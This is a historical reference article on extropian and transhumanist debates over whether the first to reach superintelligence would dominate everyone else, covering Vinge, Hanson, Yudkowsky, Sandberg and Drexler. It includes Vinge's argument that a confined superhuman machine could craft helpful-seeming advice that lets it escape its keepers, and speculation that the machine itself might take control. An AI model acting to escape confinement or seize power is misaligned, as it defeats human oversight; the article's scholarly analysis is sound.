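# Would the first to reach the Singularity rule the rest? The extropian and transhumanist debates of the 1990s and 2000s

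## Who the extropians were and what they meant by the Singularity

The extropians were a loose movement of programmers, philosophers, scientists and libertarians, most of them American, who believed that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They wanted indefinitely long lives, greater intelligence and a civilization spread through space. Extropianism was one branch of transhumanism, the wider view that humans can and should use technology to change themselves. Many extropians also expected a Singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence appears and change becomes far faster or harder to foresee. During the 1990s and 2000s they argued, among themselves and with other transhumanists, over whether the first person, group or machine to reach that intelligence would gain power over everyone else.

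### A magazine, an institute and several mailing lists

Max More, a philosophy graduate who had moved from England to California, and Tom Morrow (a pen name of Tom W. Bell) published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Morrow had coined the word "extropy" that January as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. The Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* gives 1988, but that is the year the magazine began. The Institute's launch was not announced until issue nine, according to the index of articles on Reboil's *Extropy* page.

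Bostrom thought the e-mail discussion list was perhaps the Institute's most important activity. More (1996) recalled in *Re: The Extropian Principles* that the list began in August 1991. Regulars in the mid-1990s included Robin Hanson, later an economics professor; Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; and the programmer Hal Finney. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, McClellan (1995) counted only about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. The Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and he admitted that it was just scraping by.

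K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded an older neighboring organization, the Foresight Institute, in 1986 to prepare the world for technology that could build with single atoms. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, published that year, introduced many extropians to the idea.

By the end of the decade some list members wanted to build the Singularity rather than talk about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, reported complaints that the extropians spent too little time discussing what to do now and that none of those talking had the resources to act. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. Its rules sent general ethics, and the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle, back to the Extropians list. Whether anyone *should* be first to reach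 the Singularity was the sort of question those rules excluded from the new list.

The SL4 list followed, and its first message was sent on February 6, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top level on a scale that ranks future technologies by how startling they are. In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Relations with the parent group stayed friendly. When SL4 held its first online chat, Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, thanked the Extropy Institute for the use of its server.

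### Why power was an awkward subject for this group

More published the first *Extropian Principles* in 1990 and kept revising them. In the August 1992 version, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, the first principle includes a search for more "personal power"; by January 1996 More had changed this to "effectiveness". The aim was still unlimited growth in ability, and nothing guaranteed that everyone would grow at the same rate.

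The five principles of 1996 were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, the political principle, is order that arises from many free decisions without a central planner, as in a market or a language. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and used it to explain the market. People act on what they know about their own circumstances, much of which they could not put into words. Prices carry the results of their decisions to strangers who need them. A planner would have to collect all that knowledge, and the economy would have changed by the time it arrived. The market requires only that people respect one another's persons and property, and More allowed force only against those who do not.

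Anyone strong enough to ignore property rights without penalty stands outside such an order. More's own case for cooperation has the same weakness. He drew on Robert Axelrod, who had found in computer tournaments of repeated games that players cooperate more when they expect to keep dealing with each other. More reasoned that people who lived for centuries would therefore behave better. But repeated dealings encourage cooperation because the other players can respond with rewards or punishments. A superhuman mind that nobody could reward or punish would have no such reason to cooperate, however long it expected to live.

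Hayek's argument about knowledge, if sound, shows that a planner would run an economy worse than a market would, but not that nobody could seize the planner's position. Max More believed that no amount of data processing would rescue central planning, but he was thinking of bureaucrats and their statistics. His belief is hardest to defend when the planner is a mind far cleverer than all the people it plans for.

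The extropians distrusted the usual safeguard against private domination, a public authority strong enough to prevent it, as much as they distrusted the domination itself. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) wrote, "We seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled," and rejected coercion for the supposed good of the whole. The issue of *Extropy* that carried More's essay on spontaneous order also included Bell (1991), *Privately Produced Law*. In a list post titled *Re: Moving Beyond Government "Solutions"*, one writer reported that many extropians thought competing codes of private law could more or less completely replace the state.

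More saw part of the difficulty, conceding on the list in August 1996 that spontaneous processes can produce results hostile to spontaneous order. He gave governments as his example, though he doubted that the brutality and false belief behind powerful states counted as such a process. Peter McCluskey (1996), replying under the same title, was puzzled that More thought false beliefs were inconsistent with spontaneous order. In another post in the exchange, More decided to drop the term "spontaneous order" from the Principles, partly because it might commit extropians to liking whatever such processes produced. McCluskey's doubt matters for the Singularity because, if free interaction among flawed people can end in a government, it can presumably end in a superhuman monopoly too.

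More told McClellan that the benefits of the extropian future would reach everyone over the long run, not just the rich few in the West. This helps only if the gains spread before those who get them first can use them against everyone else.

### Good's argument and Vinge's

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the reasoning behind most later talk of a runaway lead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people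 need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good opened by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. His argument implies that each generation of machines would improve on the one before, but not by how much or how quickly. He also wrote of "man" as a single party facing the machine. His argument does not cover which people would own it or what they might do to the others.

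In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) turned this into a forecast. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might come through AI, through large computer networks that "wake up", through close links between people and computers, or through biology. Once such minds drove progress, it would speed up, and they would create still greater minds in still less time. Vinge compared this step with the rise of humans, who can test a solution in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can by letting animals live or die. He argued that minds above the human level would outpace humans in the same way.

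Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, no one could prevent it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He allowed that the Singularity might prove impossible, for instance if single neurons compute so much that the hardware of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

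Vinge also thought competition would undermine safeguards. Rules strict enough to control a superhuman machine would make it less capable than one without them, and rivals would prefer the more capable machine. Drexler had proposed confining such machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also let it escape.

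Vinge's argument from competition gives a strong reason to expect a ban to fail if only some parties keep it. He mostly asserted, without showing, that a ban would also fail if all the major powers wanted it and could enforce it on one another. His argument also implies that if the advantage is too great for anyone to forgo, being first is worth a great deal, but he did not work out how much.

Vinge touched on who might hold the power. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building intelligent machines, until an informal reviewer pointed out that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from nothing might be kinder. He added that much of this deadliness may be unnecessary today, when losers adopt the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. Both optimists and pessimists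 about a first mover could draw on this passage.

Writers also disagreed about what the word Singularity meant. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence its essence. In the 1996 Principles, More described a time when everything would be so different, and changing so fast, that nobody could accurately foresee life beyond it, and he said only that "some of us" expected it. The definition affects the question of power, because someone can be first to build a superhuman mind but not first to reach a period of rapid change that everyone lives through together.

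### The vocabulary of the debate

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, from physics to negotiation. List members often called one an "SI" or a "Power". Vinge distinguished minds that are only faster than ours, which he called weak superhumanity, from minds that are different in kind. A human-level mind running a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. He suggested that a dog's mind running at that speed might still never reach a human insight.

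Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer, and the resulting mind is called an upload. Bostrom describes the procedure as scanning a particular brain in detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and emulating the whole on a powerful computer. One extropian told McClellan that he looked forward to having several bodies and several copies of himself.

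Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing things with machines that place atoms precisely and can copy themselves. The Extropy Institute's example was a desktop factory that could build almost anything, including a copy of itself within hours. Even if each factory took a full day to copy itself, one would become 1,024 in ten days, given enough raw material and energy. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that non-biological machines of this kind are impossible. Bostrom answered in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning.

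Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI that could repeatedly improve its own design. It might find a faster way to search for improvements in its own code, then use that method to search for more. It would not have to start out smarter than humans.

A takeoff is the rise from human-level to far superhuman intelligence. In a hard takeoff, this takes hours to months. Vinge pointed to Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes happen within hours. A soft takeoff takes years to decades. For example, an AI industry might overtake people one profession at a time over twenty years, while rival firms copied each other's designs.

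### What survives of the argument

More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a member on August 3 that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. The missing period includes the months after Vinge's paper, so the list's first reactions to it are lost unless individual members kept them. The gap also makes ideas hard to date, because an argument in a 1997 post may be new or may repeat earlier posts that were not archived.

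The magazine fills part of the gap. Its seventeen printed issues ran from 1988 to 1996. Issue twelve included a forum on "nanarchy", or automated police and defense systems, with Hanson, Finney and Drexler among the contributors. Deku-shrub (2017) collected most of the issues in *Rescuing the Extropy Magazine archives*, and a commenter who had scanned more of them later reported that only the second was still missing.

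Later messages are plentiful. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* gives a total of about 256,000, including the successor list. But a few prolific writers, including Hanson, Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky, wrote much of the argument over power, and their posts are poor evidence of what several hundred quieter subscribers believed.

### Four questions in one

The claim that the first to reach the Singularity would rule the rest combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. One is that a lead would grow, which is likely if Good's loop runs quickly but not if those behind can adopt the leader's methods. Even a growing lead may not give control, because a mind can be far ahead in thought and still depend on other people's factories, weapons or willing help. If it does give control, the holder might be the machine's owner, an amplified elite or the machine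 itself, depending on whether Good's condition of docility is met. The last issue is what could restrain whoever holds control. This was hardest to resolve for people who had rejected rulers of every kind, because they had also ruled out any authority that might have provided the restraint.

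## Does a lead grow or spread? The 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity

Robin Hanson, then a health policy researcher at Berkeley who also wrote about economic growth, thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too widely to test the idea, so in 1998 he organized a written symposium on Vinge's version of it. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge answered their comments. From September 6 to 20, the commenters and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea on the Extropians list. Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited, but none sent a comment.

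Vinge remarked that commenters most often criticized his claim that life after the Singularity would be unknowable, and he offered a milder version, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". This dispute has little bearing on who would hold power. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, thought the central issue was timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman machines might transform the world over a billion years, but Vinge expected the same within a few years of their arrival.

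If everyone accelerates together, the world can change beyond recognition without any one group pulling ahead. Whether one group gains power over the rest depends on how fast the leader improves compared with how fast its methods spread to everyone else. Anders Sandberg's comment was about this comparison.

### Sandberg on growth and diffusion

Sandberg asked whether rapid progress might leave "just one small group" totally dominant in technology. He first argued that differences between groups will grow if technological change builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads. If two countries with incomes of 100 and 10 both double their incomes, the gap between them also doubles, from 90 to 180. Sandberg wrote that many poor nations were doing reasonably well but looked almost static beside the West, which could better afford the scientists and engineers who would produce the next round of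 growth.

Sandberg thought technological change had been cumulative so far. Solving a problem creates new problems and possibilities, which other people earn a living by addressing. Societies rarely lose useful techniques for good. Knowledge of Roman concrete vanished with Rome, but later engineers could generally do what earlier ones did and a little more. Sandberg did not take this as proof that growth would continue at the same pace. World population growth had also looked exponential, but most models now projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion. He also imagined atomic-scale chips arriving in 2030 instead of 2020. The computer industry would keep changing during those ten years, and by the time the chips came it might have turned to large arrays of parallel processors and lost interest in them.

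Sandberg weighed growth against diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who have it first to everyone else. A new product usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts and rich people buy it first, then ownership rises steeply and levels off. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when few but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizable share of the population did, and owning one no longer impressed anybody. Newer products also had steeper curves than older ones. Sandberg used this to argue against the fear that the rich would breed themselves into a genetic upper class. Genetic advantages take generations to show, so a lasting gap would appear only if gene therapy took much longer than that to spread, which he thought highly unlikely.

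The reply works for gene therapy because the advantage accumulates slowly. A technology that takes twenty years to spread would not help anyone catch up with a mind that improves itself every week. Adoption curves also show who uses a product, and a person who buys a phone does not learn to design the next one. A leader could sell its products to the whole world and keep its most valuable methods to itself.

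Sandberg did consider how know-how spreads. People sell it, and both sides can gain because the seller still has the idea afterward. Scientists publish, so a newcomer who has contributed nothing can use what the whole community knows. He also invoked comparative advantage, the economists' finding that a strong producer gains by trading even with one who is worse at everything. Suppose a leader can make either 100 tools or 50 sacks of grain in a day, and a follower either one tool or two sacks. The leader gives up two tools for each sack it produces, while the follower gives up only half a tool. If they swap one tool for one sack, both gain.

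Sandberg hoped this would give leaders a reason to teach, because better-taught partners make better customers. He also saw that people with valuable information might trade it mainly with one another and leave out those with nothing to offer. Comparative advantage implies only that both sides can gain from trade. The leader may still take most of the gain, which would widen the gap even as everyone gets richer.

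Sandberg's most original argument concerned the smallest group that could keep advancing on its own. As knowledge grows, no one can master all of it, so a development project needs specialists from many fields. A small group will lack some of them, and if it hires them, it is no longer small. He guessed that the minimum lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. If so, no laboratory or circle of friends could leave the rest of the world behind in every field at once. This was one reason he doubted that anyone would gain a dominant technology, his term for one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over all others.

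The argument depends on expertise staying in human heads. An organization that could copy a trained machine mind would need to train each kind of specialist only once. Vinge wrote in reply that one symptom of the Singularity really developing would be that the best research groups no longer suffered crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. Sandberg's minimum is therefore a good reason to expect that no small group will break away before the Singularity, but a much weaker reason to expect the same afterward.

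Vinge also doubted that latecomers would keep one of their traditional advantages. Backward regions had sometimes caught up by installing the newest equipment while the leaders kept using what they had already paid for. He expected new infrastructure to become so much better and so cheap to install that the leaders would throw the old away. Something like a third world might then exist throughout the rich countries, "perhaps even city block by city block".

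Damien Sullivan, another commenter, gave a different reason why a lead could last. He argued on the list that the West could make things other regions could not, even when people there fully understood the products, because it relied on mass literacy, general trust, and dependable contracts and property rights. These did not spread as easily as a design. Sandberg's examples of diffusion were mostly goods and published results. If a group's advantage lies in how its members work together, outsiders may read everything it publishes and still fall behind.

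Sandberg wrote that intelligence-amplifying technologies would speed up growth but might speed up diffusion just as much, and he saw no obvious winner.

### Yudkowsky's case for runaway feedback

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a lead to grow so quickly that its spread to others would hardly matter. In his comment, he described a slow stage, lasting up to a generation, in which the first people or machines with superhuman abilities speed up progress. They then build a seed AI, and the next stage might take a fraction of a second.

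A popular essay by Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with computer chips. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Continued forever, these intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. When Hanson attacked this argument, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant it as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a forecast.

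Yudkowsky (1998) made a different, technical case in *Singularity Analysis*, which related a program's intelligence to its computing power and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent program is better at rewriting its own code to be more efficient. The added efficiency makes it more intelligent on the same hardware, and it can then look for a further rewrite. If each gain leads to another only half as large, a first gain of 1 brings 1/2, then 1/4, and the total never exceeds 2. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues until something else stops it. He called the level at which this begins the Transcend Point.

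Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would come before human level, when a program had to understand its own architecture. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules of thumb, had stalled because it could not program itself for new subjects. A program that got past this barrier could give itself new abilities. It might have a sense for code comparable to human sight, and could debug a large program as easily as a person sees that a picture hangs crooked. Yudkowsky also thought that early designs would probably waste computing power, so the first seed AI might need a hundred times as much as a human brain. Once it learned to run efficiently, it could run its old mind on 1 percent of its hardware and use the rest for further growth.

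He also answered the claim that one mind cannot match the accumulated experience of billions of people. Six billion people may know a trillion words between them, he wrote, but an AI that has heard only a hundred can overtake them if it has worked out the concept of a letter. This assumes that most human knowledge can be generated from a few basic elements, as words can from letters. Much of what engineers and doctors know cannot, because it consists of separate facts about materials, bodies and earlier failures.

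Despite his confident tone, Yudkowsky conceded that the roughly equal intelligence of all humans might mark a bottleneck that machines would hit too. A seed AI could then stay at human level for years, though he thought ten was the limit. His firmer predictions left rivals almost no time to react. On September 18 he told the list that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and as much computing power as a human brain, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

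That May, Dan Clemmensen, a programmer on the list, had written that he expected the first superintelligence to be one person working with a computer. The computer's share of the partnership would grow so quickly that he saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. (Bostrom was already using the word "singleton" for a power with no external competition.) Clemmensen's conclusion requires the feedback to run faster than rivals can copy it or discover it for themselves.

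### Hanson's objections

Hanson's main objection was that improvements get harder. Anyone with a list of possible improvements tries the easy and valuable ones first. Students learn how to learn, but schooling does not make them infinitely productive, because teachers cover the most useful ideas early. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating. Engineers had used ever better computers to design chips, but chips had kept improving at about the same rate because the design problems had also become harder.

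He also distinguished a jump in output from a jump in growth. If a cleverer or faster machine makes some kinds of production cheaper, the world becomes richer once, but that alone does not permanently raise its growth rate. He disputed the idea that progress keeps pace with the speed of the minds behind it, observing that progress had accelerated over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up enormously in the twentieth century without much effect on overall growth. Hal Finney replied that computers had so far supplied too little of the world's total thinking to matter, but might matter a great deal once they supplied most of it. His reply is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test before that happens.

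Hanson then said that growth was social in every case he knew of. A whole economy improved together, through many small improvements that people made in different places. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy big wins when nobody else ever had. Yudkowsky answered that all of these cases had the wrong structure, because evolution had designed human brains and humans could not redesign them, whereas a seed AI would redesign itself. He wrote this as y' = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. But he said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow this equation, which he had written only to show that other people's analogies were flawed.

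Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, thought cultures already fitted the description, because adults can change what they teach the young, and so a culture can improve itself as much as it likes. He wrote that growth rates had changed sharply in the past, but levels had not suddenly leapt. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply by a hundred in a few years. Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, granted that any one mind works through its best ideas first, but held that an AI would write a new and better list of ideas after every jump in its intelligence. Hanson replied that this was also true of the other growth processes he had named, and that they had rarely produced growth faster than exponential. He accepted that an AI might be an exception and asked for an argument that it would be.

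The two also disagreed about how many insights AI needed. Hanson said that if half a dozen big ideas accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on a page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky summed up five of them in about a sentence each. He added that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand.

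Neither man pointed out that a great insight that can put one group far ahead overnight could also let every competent rival follow if a single page leaked. A design that depends on ten thousand small tricks is harder to steal, but one group is unlikely to find them all by itself. Hanson's view of AI therefore implies slower growth and slower copying, while Yudkowsky's implies a possibly enormous lead that might not survive a leak. On Yudkowsky's view, the lead lasts only if the insight stays secret or the takeoff is over before anyone else can learn it.

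By September 17, Hanson thought Yudkowsky was the only person there willing to defend explosive growth. He listed processes such as the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and scientific progress, and asked which ones Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. If the answer was none, he wanted a concise statement of the theory and of what could count as evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the choice was between arguing about the dynamics of a specific AI design and "battling analogies", which nobody could win. He had a point, but the specific design was his own, and nobody had built it. A day later he posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each participant sees the Singularity in terms of their own profession.

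Hanson had the better evidence, but all of it came from processes in which the improver could rebuild itself only slowly and in part. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast mode of growth. People's impatience to consume limits investment in the slow mode, while only the world's total wealth limits it in the fast mode. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. He and Yudkowsky both thought very fast growth was possible, but they disagreed about when it would come and whether the whole economy or a single machine would grow that fast.

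### A Surge, and the people who stay behind

In his comment, Max More accepted human-level AI but questioned everything Vinge expected to follow from it. He pointed out that the world already contained billions of human-level intelligences, and that its cognitive scientists had not yet made anybody much smarter. A faster human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for results. He thought the step to real superintelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

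Even if superintelligence came suddenly, More wrote, it would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others", and it would have to work mostly at the pace of the slower organizations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganized well enough for the gains to show up in productivity. One superintelligence, or a few, would therefore not speed up the world very much. More thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer union of people and machines, in which case it could spread quickly to many people at once. He summed up his forecast as "a Surge, not a Singularity".

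This is the strongest case from 1998 that a mind could be far ahead and still change the world slowly. It is less convincing as an argument that such a mind would have to share power. A company that depends on thousands of suppliers can dominate all of them if each needs the company more than the company needs any one of them. More also made an exception for a world in which full nanotechnology and robotics arrive before the superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument*, described such a world, in which nanotechnology lets people upload human minds onto computers the size of a sugar cube, each with about a million times the processing power of a brain. In that world, the slowness of physical change, the main limit in More's argument, would already be gone.

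Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, predicted that most of humanity would not take part in the Singularity. In physics, an equation whose solution shoots off to infinity usually stops doing so if one adds a "resistive term", something like friction. Benford argued that in real life, glitches and power failures always provide such resistance. A small group might still advance out of sight, but it would have to protect its physical necessities from an envious and outraged majority. Benford wrote that power over matter would still depend on dealing with the rest of us.

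Vinge disagreed only with that last point, since he thought the transcendent minds would soon have their own infrastructure. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and fellow commenter, found a useful distinction in Benford's remarks. The time an individual needs to pass through the Singularity may have little to do with the time a whole population needs, and each requires its own argument (Nielsen 1998, *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*). He was less impressed by the forecast itself, because a superintelligence might find a way around the friction, and if the friction only caused delays, nothing would stop the rest of humanity from following later.

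Some people might not want to follow. Sandberg returned to this in 2000 and thought it entirely acceptable to stay behind because of one's values. He thought ethical posthumans would want to be sure that nobody had stayed behind out of habit or misinformation, so they would have to give others an honest picture of what they were missing. But people who choose to stay behind are about as exposed to the leader's power as those who could not keep up.

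In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) considered a very hard takeoff most likely, but he expected it to happen in "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning large networks of small processors, with no obvious leader. He ranked second the possibility that programmers would never learn to manage such complexity and no Singularity would occur. He ranked the amplification of human intelligence and "Metaman" equal third. Metaman treats humanity and its machines as a single organism, and Vinge expected it to bring a gentle takeoff.

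Hanson had hoped that Vinge would defend his timing in detail. On September 16 he gave up and wrote "O.K. Uncle" to the list. He had decided that Vinge's concept amounted to little more than the claim that superhumans would bring big changes.

### A model with two groups

Sandberg had tried to settle the matter with equations a little over six months before the list discussion opened. In a post of February 1998, Sandberg gave each of N players a level of technology, Y. Every player grows at the same rate k and also learns from the others. The number l measures how strongly knowledge flows between players, and m is the cost of sharing it:

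Y<sub>n</sub>' = kY<sub>n</sub> + l(ΣY<sub>i</sub> − NmY<sub>n</sub>)

Subtracting one player's equation from another's shows that the difference between them grows at the rate k − lmN. When leaders lose almost nothing by sharing, as on the internet, m is close to zero and the difference keeps growing however much they share. To close the gap, they would have to slow their own growth. Sandberg concluded that differences would probably increase as any period of fast growth approached.

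The same equations support a more hopeful reading. The growth rate of all players' combined total exceeds that of the difference between any two players by lN, whatever sharing costs. The difference may grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks as a proportion of the total. Take two players who start at 10 and 1, with k = 0.30, l = 0.05 and free sharing. After ten years they stand at about 391 and 210. The difference has grown from 9 to 181, but the leader now has less than twice as much as the other player, down from ten times as much. In a contest for resources or military strength, the ratio usually matters more than the difference.

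Sandberg's model builds in this convergence by giving all players the same rate of growth. The following model, which is this reference's own illustration and comes from none of the participants, drops that assumption. A leader at level A grows at rate a. A follower at level B grows at rate b and also closes a fraction d of the gap each year:

A' = aA

B' = bB + d(A − B)

While the leader is only slightly ahead, the follower has little to copy, and the leader's faster growth widens the ratio A/B. As the lead grows, the follower can copy more, until the two effects balance. The ratio then stays at 1 + (a − b)/d.

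| Leader's rate (a) | Follower's own rate (b) | Catch-up rate (d) | Lasting ratio A/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |

If the leader grows at a rate of 0.30, the follower grows at 0.10 on its own, and the catch-up rate is 0.10, the leader ends up permanently three times ahead. The follower then grows as fast as the leader but remains a little under four years behind. Halving the catch-up rate raises the lead to fivefold. With no copying, the ratio grows without limit, so secrecy matters a great deal. Sandberg similarly warned in February that secretly planned jumps could let one player become dominant before anyone reacted, and he recommended that the leading players insist on openness from one another.

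A stable ratio can still be large. In the last row, the leader doubles about every 25 days and settles at a hundred times the follower's level. Even that understates the gap, because the follower would have to absorb nearly ten times its own technology every year to hold that ratio.

Now let growth feed on itself, as Yudkowsky expected, so that doubling the level quadruples the speed of improvement:

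A' = kA²

B' = kB² + d(A − B)

The ratio now narrows as long as B is below d/k and widens once B is above it. With k = 0.01 and d = 0.10, the threshold is 10. A leader at 20 grows by 20 percent a year, while a follower at 5 grows by 35 percent, mostly by copying, and gains ground. With the leader at 40 and the follower at 20, the rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the follower loses ground. The threshold applies to the follower's level because copying makes up a smaller share of its growth as it advances.

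Suppose the two start at 20 and 5. The lead shrinks from fourfold to about 3.4-fold in the first two years, then grows, passing sixfold halfway through the fifth year. Anyone who measured the gap in year two would have concluded that diffusion was closing it. By the end of year five the leader's level becomes infinite, which is physically impossible, so the model holds only while the feedback lasts. Peter McCluskey complained in his comment that the word "singularity" encouraged people to forget this and to replace S-shaped curves with vertical ones.

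The two camps disagreed about which pair of equations describes the world. Hanson's view that improvements get harder as the easy ones run out fits the first pair, and the slow institutions More described would limit the leader's rate in either. Yudkowsky put the seed AI in the second pair, with a takeoff so short that d is effectively zero. Later theory gives him some support. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found that in the models economists and futurists had proposed, even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Any power of A above 1, not only the square, therefore leads to the same runaway. The models do not establish whether a self-improving program would have increasing returns.

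Hanson could also have accepted the second pair and denied that A stands for one project. He granted that there was reason to think growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger. If the leader is the whole economy, growth can lead to faster growth without leaving most people behind.

Sandberg suggested that smarter minds might also learn faster from others, which changes the second model again. If the follower's catch-up rate rises in proportion to its own level, so that d becomes cB, the threshold disappears. The gap then narrows at every level if c is larger than k and widens at every level if c is smaller, so the result depends on whether intelligence speeds up imitation more than invention. Nobody in 1998 had measured either number for AI, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing over the same question ten years later.

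## How a lead could become control: nanotechnology, dominant technologies and the singleton

A group can be years ahead in research and still have no way to make anyone obey it. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described how it might gain that power through the assembler, the self-copying machine on which molecular nanotechnology would depend. He called whichever group is ahead when assemblers first work the "leading force", and he expected it to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage.

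Drexler compared assemblers with nuclear weapons. A state can use bombs to destroy armies and spread terror, but not to occupy a country or govern its people, and owning them had not ended guerrilla wars. Assemblers combined with advanced AI could do the work of an occupying army. Drexler wrote that an aggressive state could use them to rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis", or a nation of armed and dedicated fighters.

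A government could also use these machines against its own population. Rulers have usually needed workers to supply them and soldiers to protect them, and both can refuse. Drexler feared that totalitarian states might get rid of most of their people if they no longer needed either.

Self-copying can make a short lead very large. According to Drexler, a country could once fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal. Suppose two rivals each begin with one assembler, every assembler copies itself once an hour, and one rival starts a day before the other. When the second rival starts, the first already has 2<sup>24</sup> assemblers, or about 17 million. The first keeps that ratio while both keep doubling. It also runs out of its own raw material a day earlier and can use that day to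 take its rival's.

But 17 million assemblers are of little military use to a group that has not designed any weapons for them to build. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom expected that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring fast progress but no Singularity, because complex machines would be so hard to design that it would be several years before nanotechnology produced most goods. Sandberg similarly thought that people might be able to make powerful nanodevices without knowing how to use them well. Drexler's answer was automated engineering. A leading force with design systems a million times faster than human engineers would gain the equivalent of a million years of engineering by running them for a year. The claim that a one-day lag would be fatal therefore depends on AI at least as much as on assemblers.

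### The leading force's choices

Drexler did not think anyone could stop the technology. If some researchers gave it up, others would carry on, and a successful campaign against it in a democracy would only let a more repressive state take the lead. He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but he saw two obstacles. First, biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military and economic benefits, so negotiators would find no natural point at which to stop research. Second, a ban would be hard to enforce, because inspectors who can count reactors and missiles cannot be sure what "some hacker in a basement" is about to achieve.

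One power might instead impose a ban by force, but it would first have to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed states. Everyone else would then have to trust a major technological power that had shown it was willing to fight to give up the research it had forbidden them. Drexler doubted that it would give up that research, or that it could keep watch over the whole world forever.

Drexler was writing during the Cold War, and he assumed that the Western democracies would lead and the Soviet Union would be their main rival. If the democracies raced ahead alone, Soviet intelligence would find out, and Soviet leaders might attack while they still could. If each side tried to match the other, the one-day lag would make the balance unstable. Drexler took the idea of sharing the work seriously. The two countries had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, and any treaty limiting the research would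 require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories so closely that they might as well be working together. But sharing would give both sides fearsome weapons and no defense. He compared them to two gunmen with their weapons drawn, who have equal power even though the one who shoots first survives.

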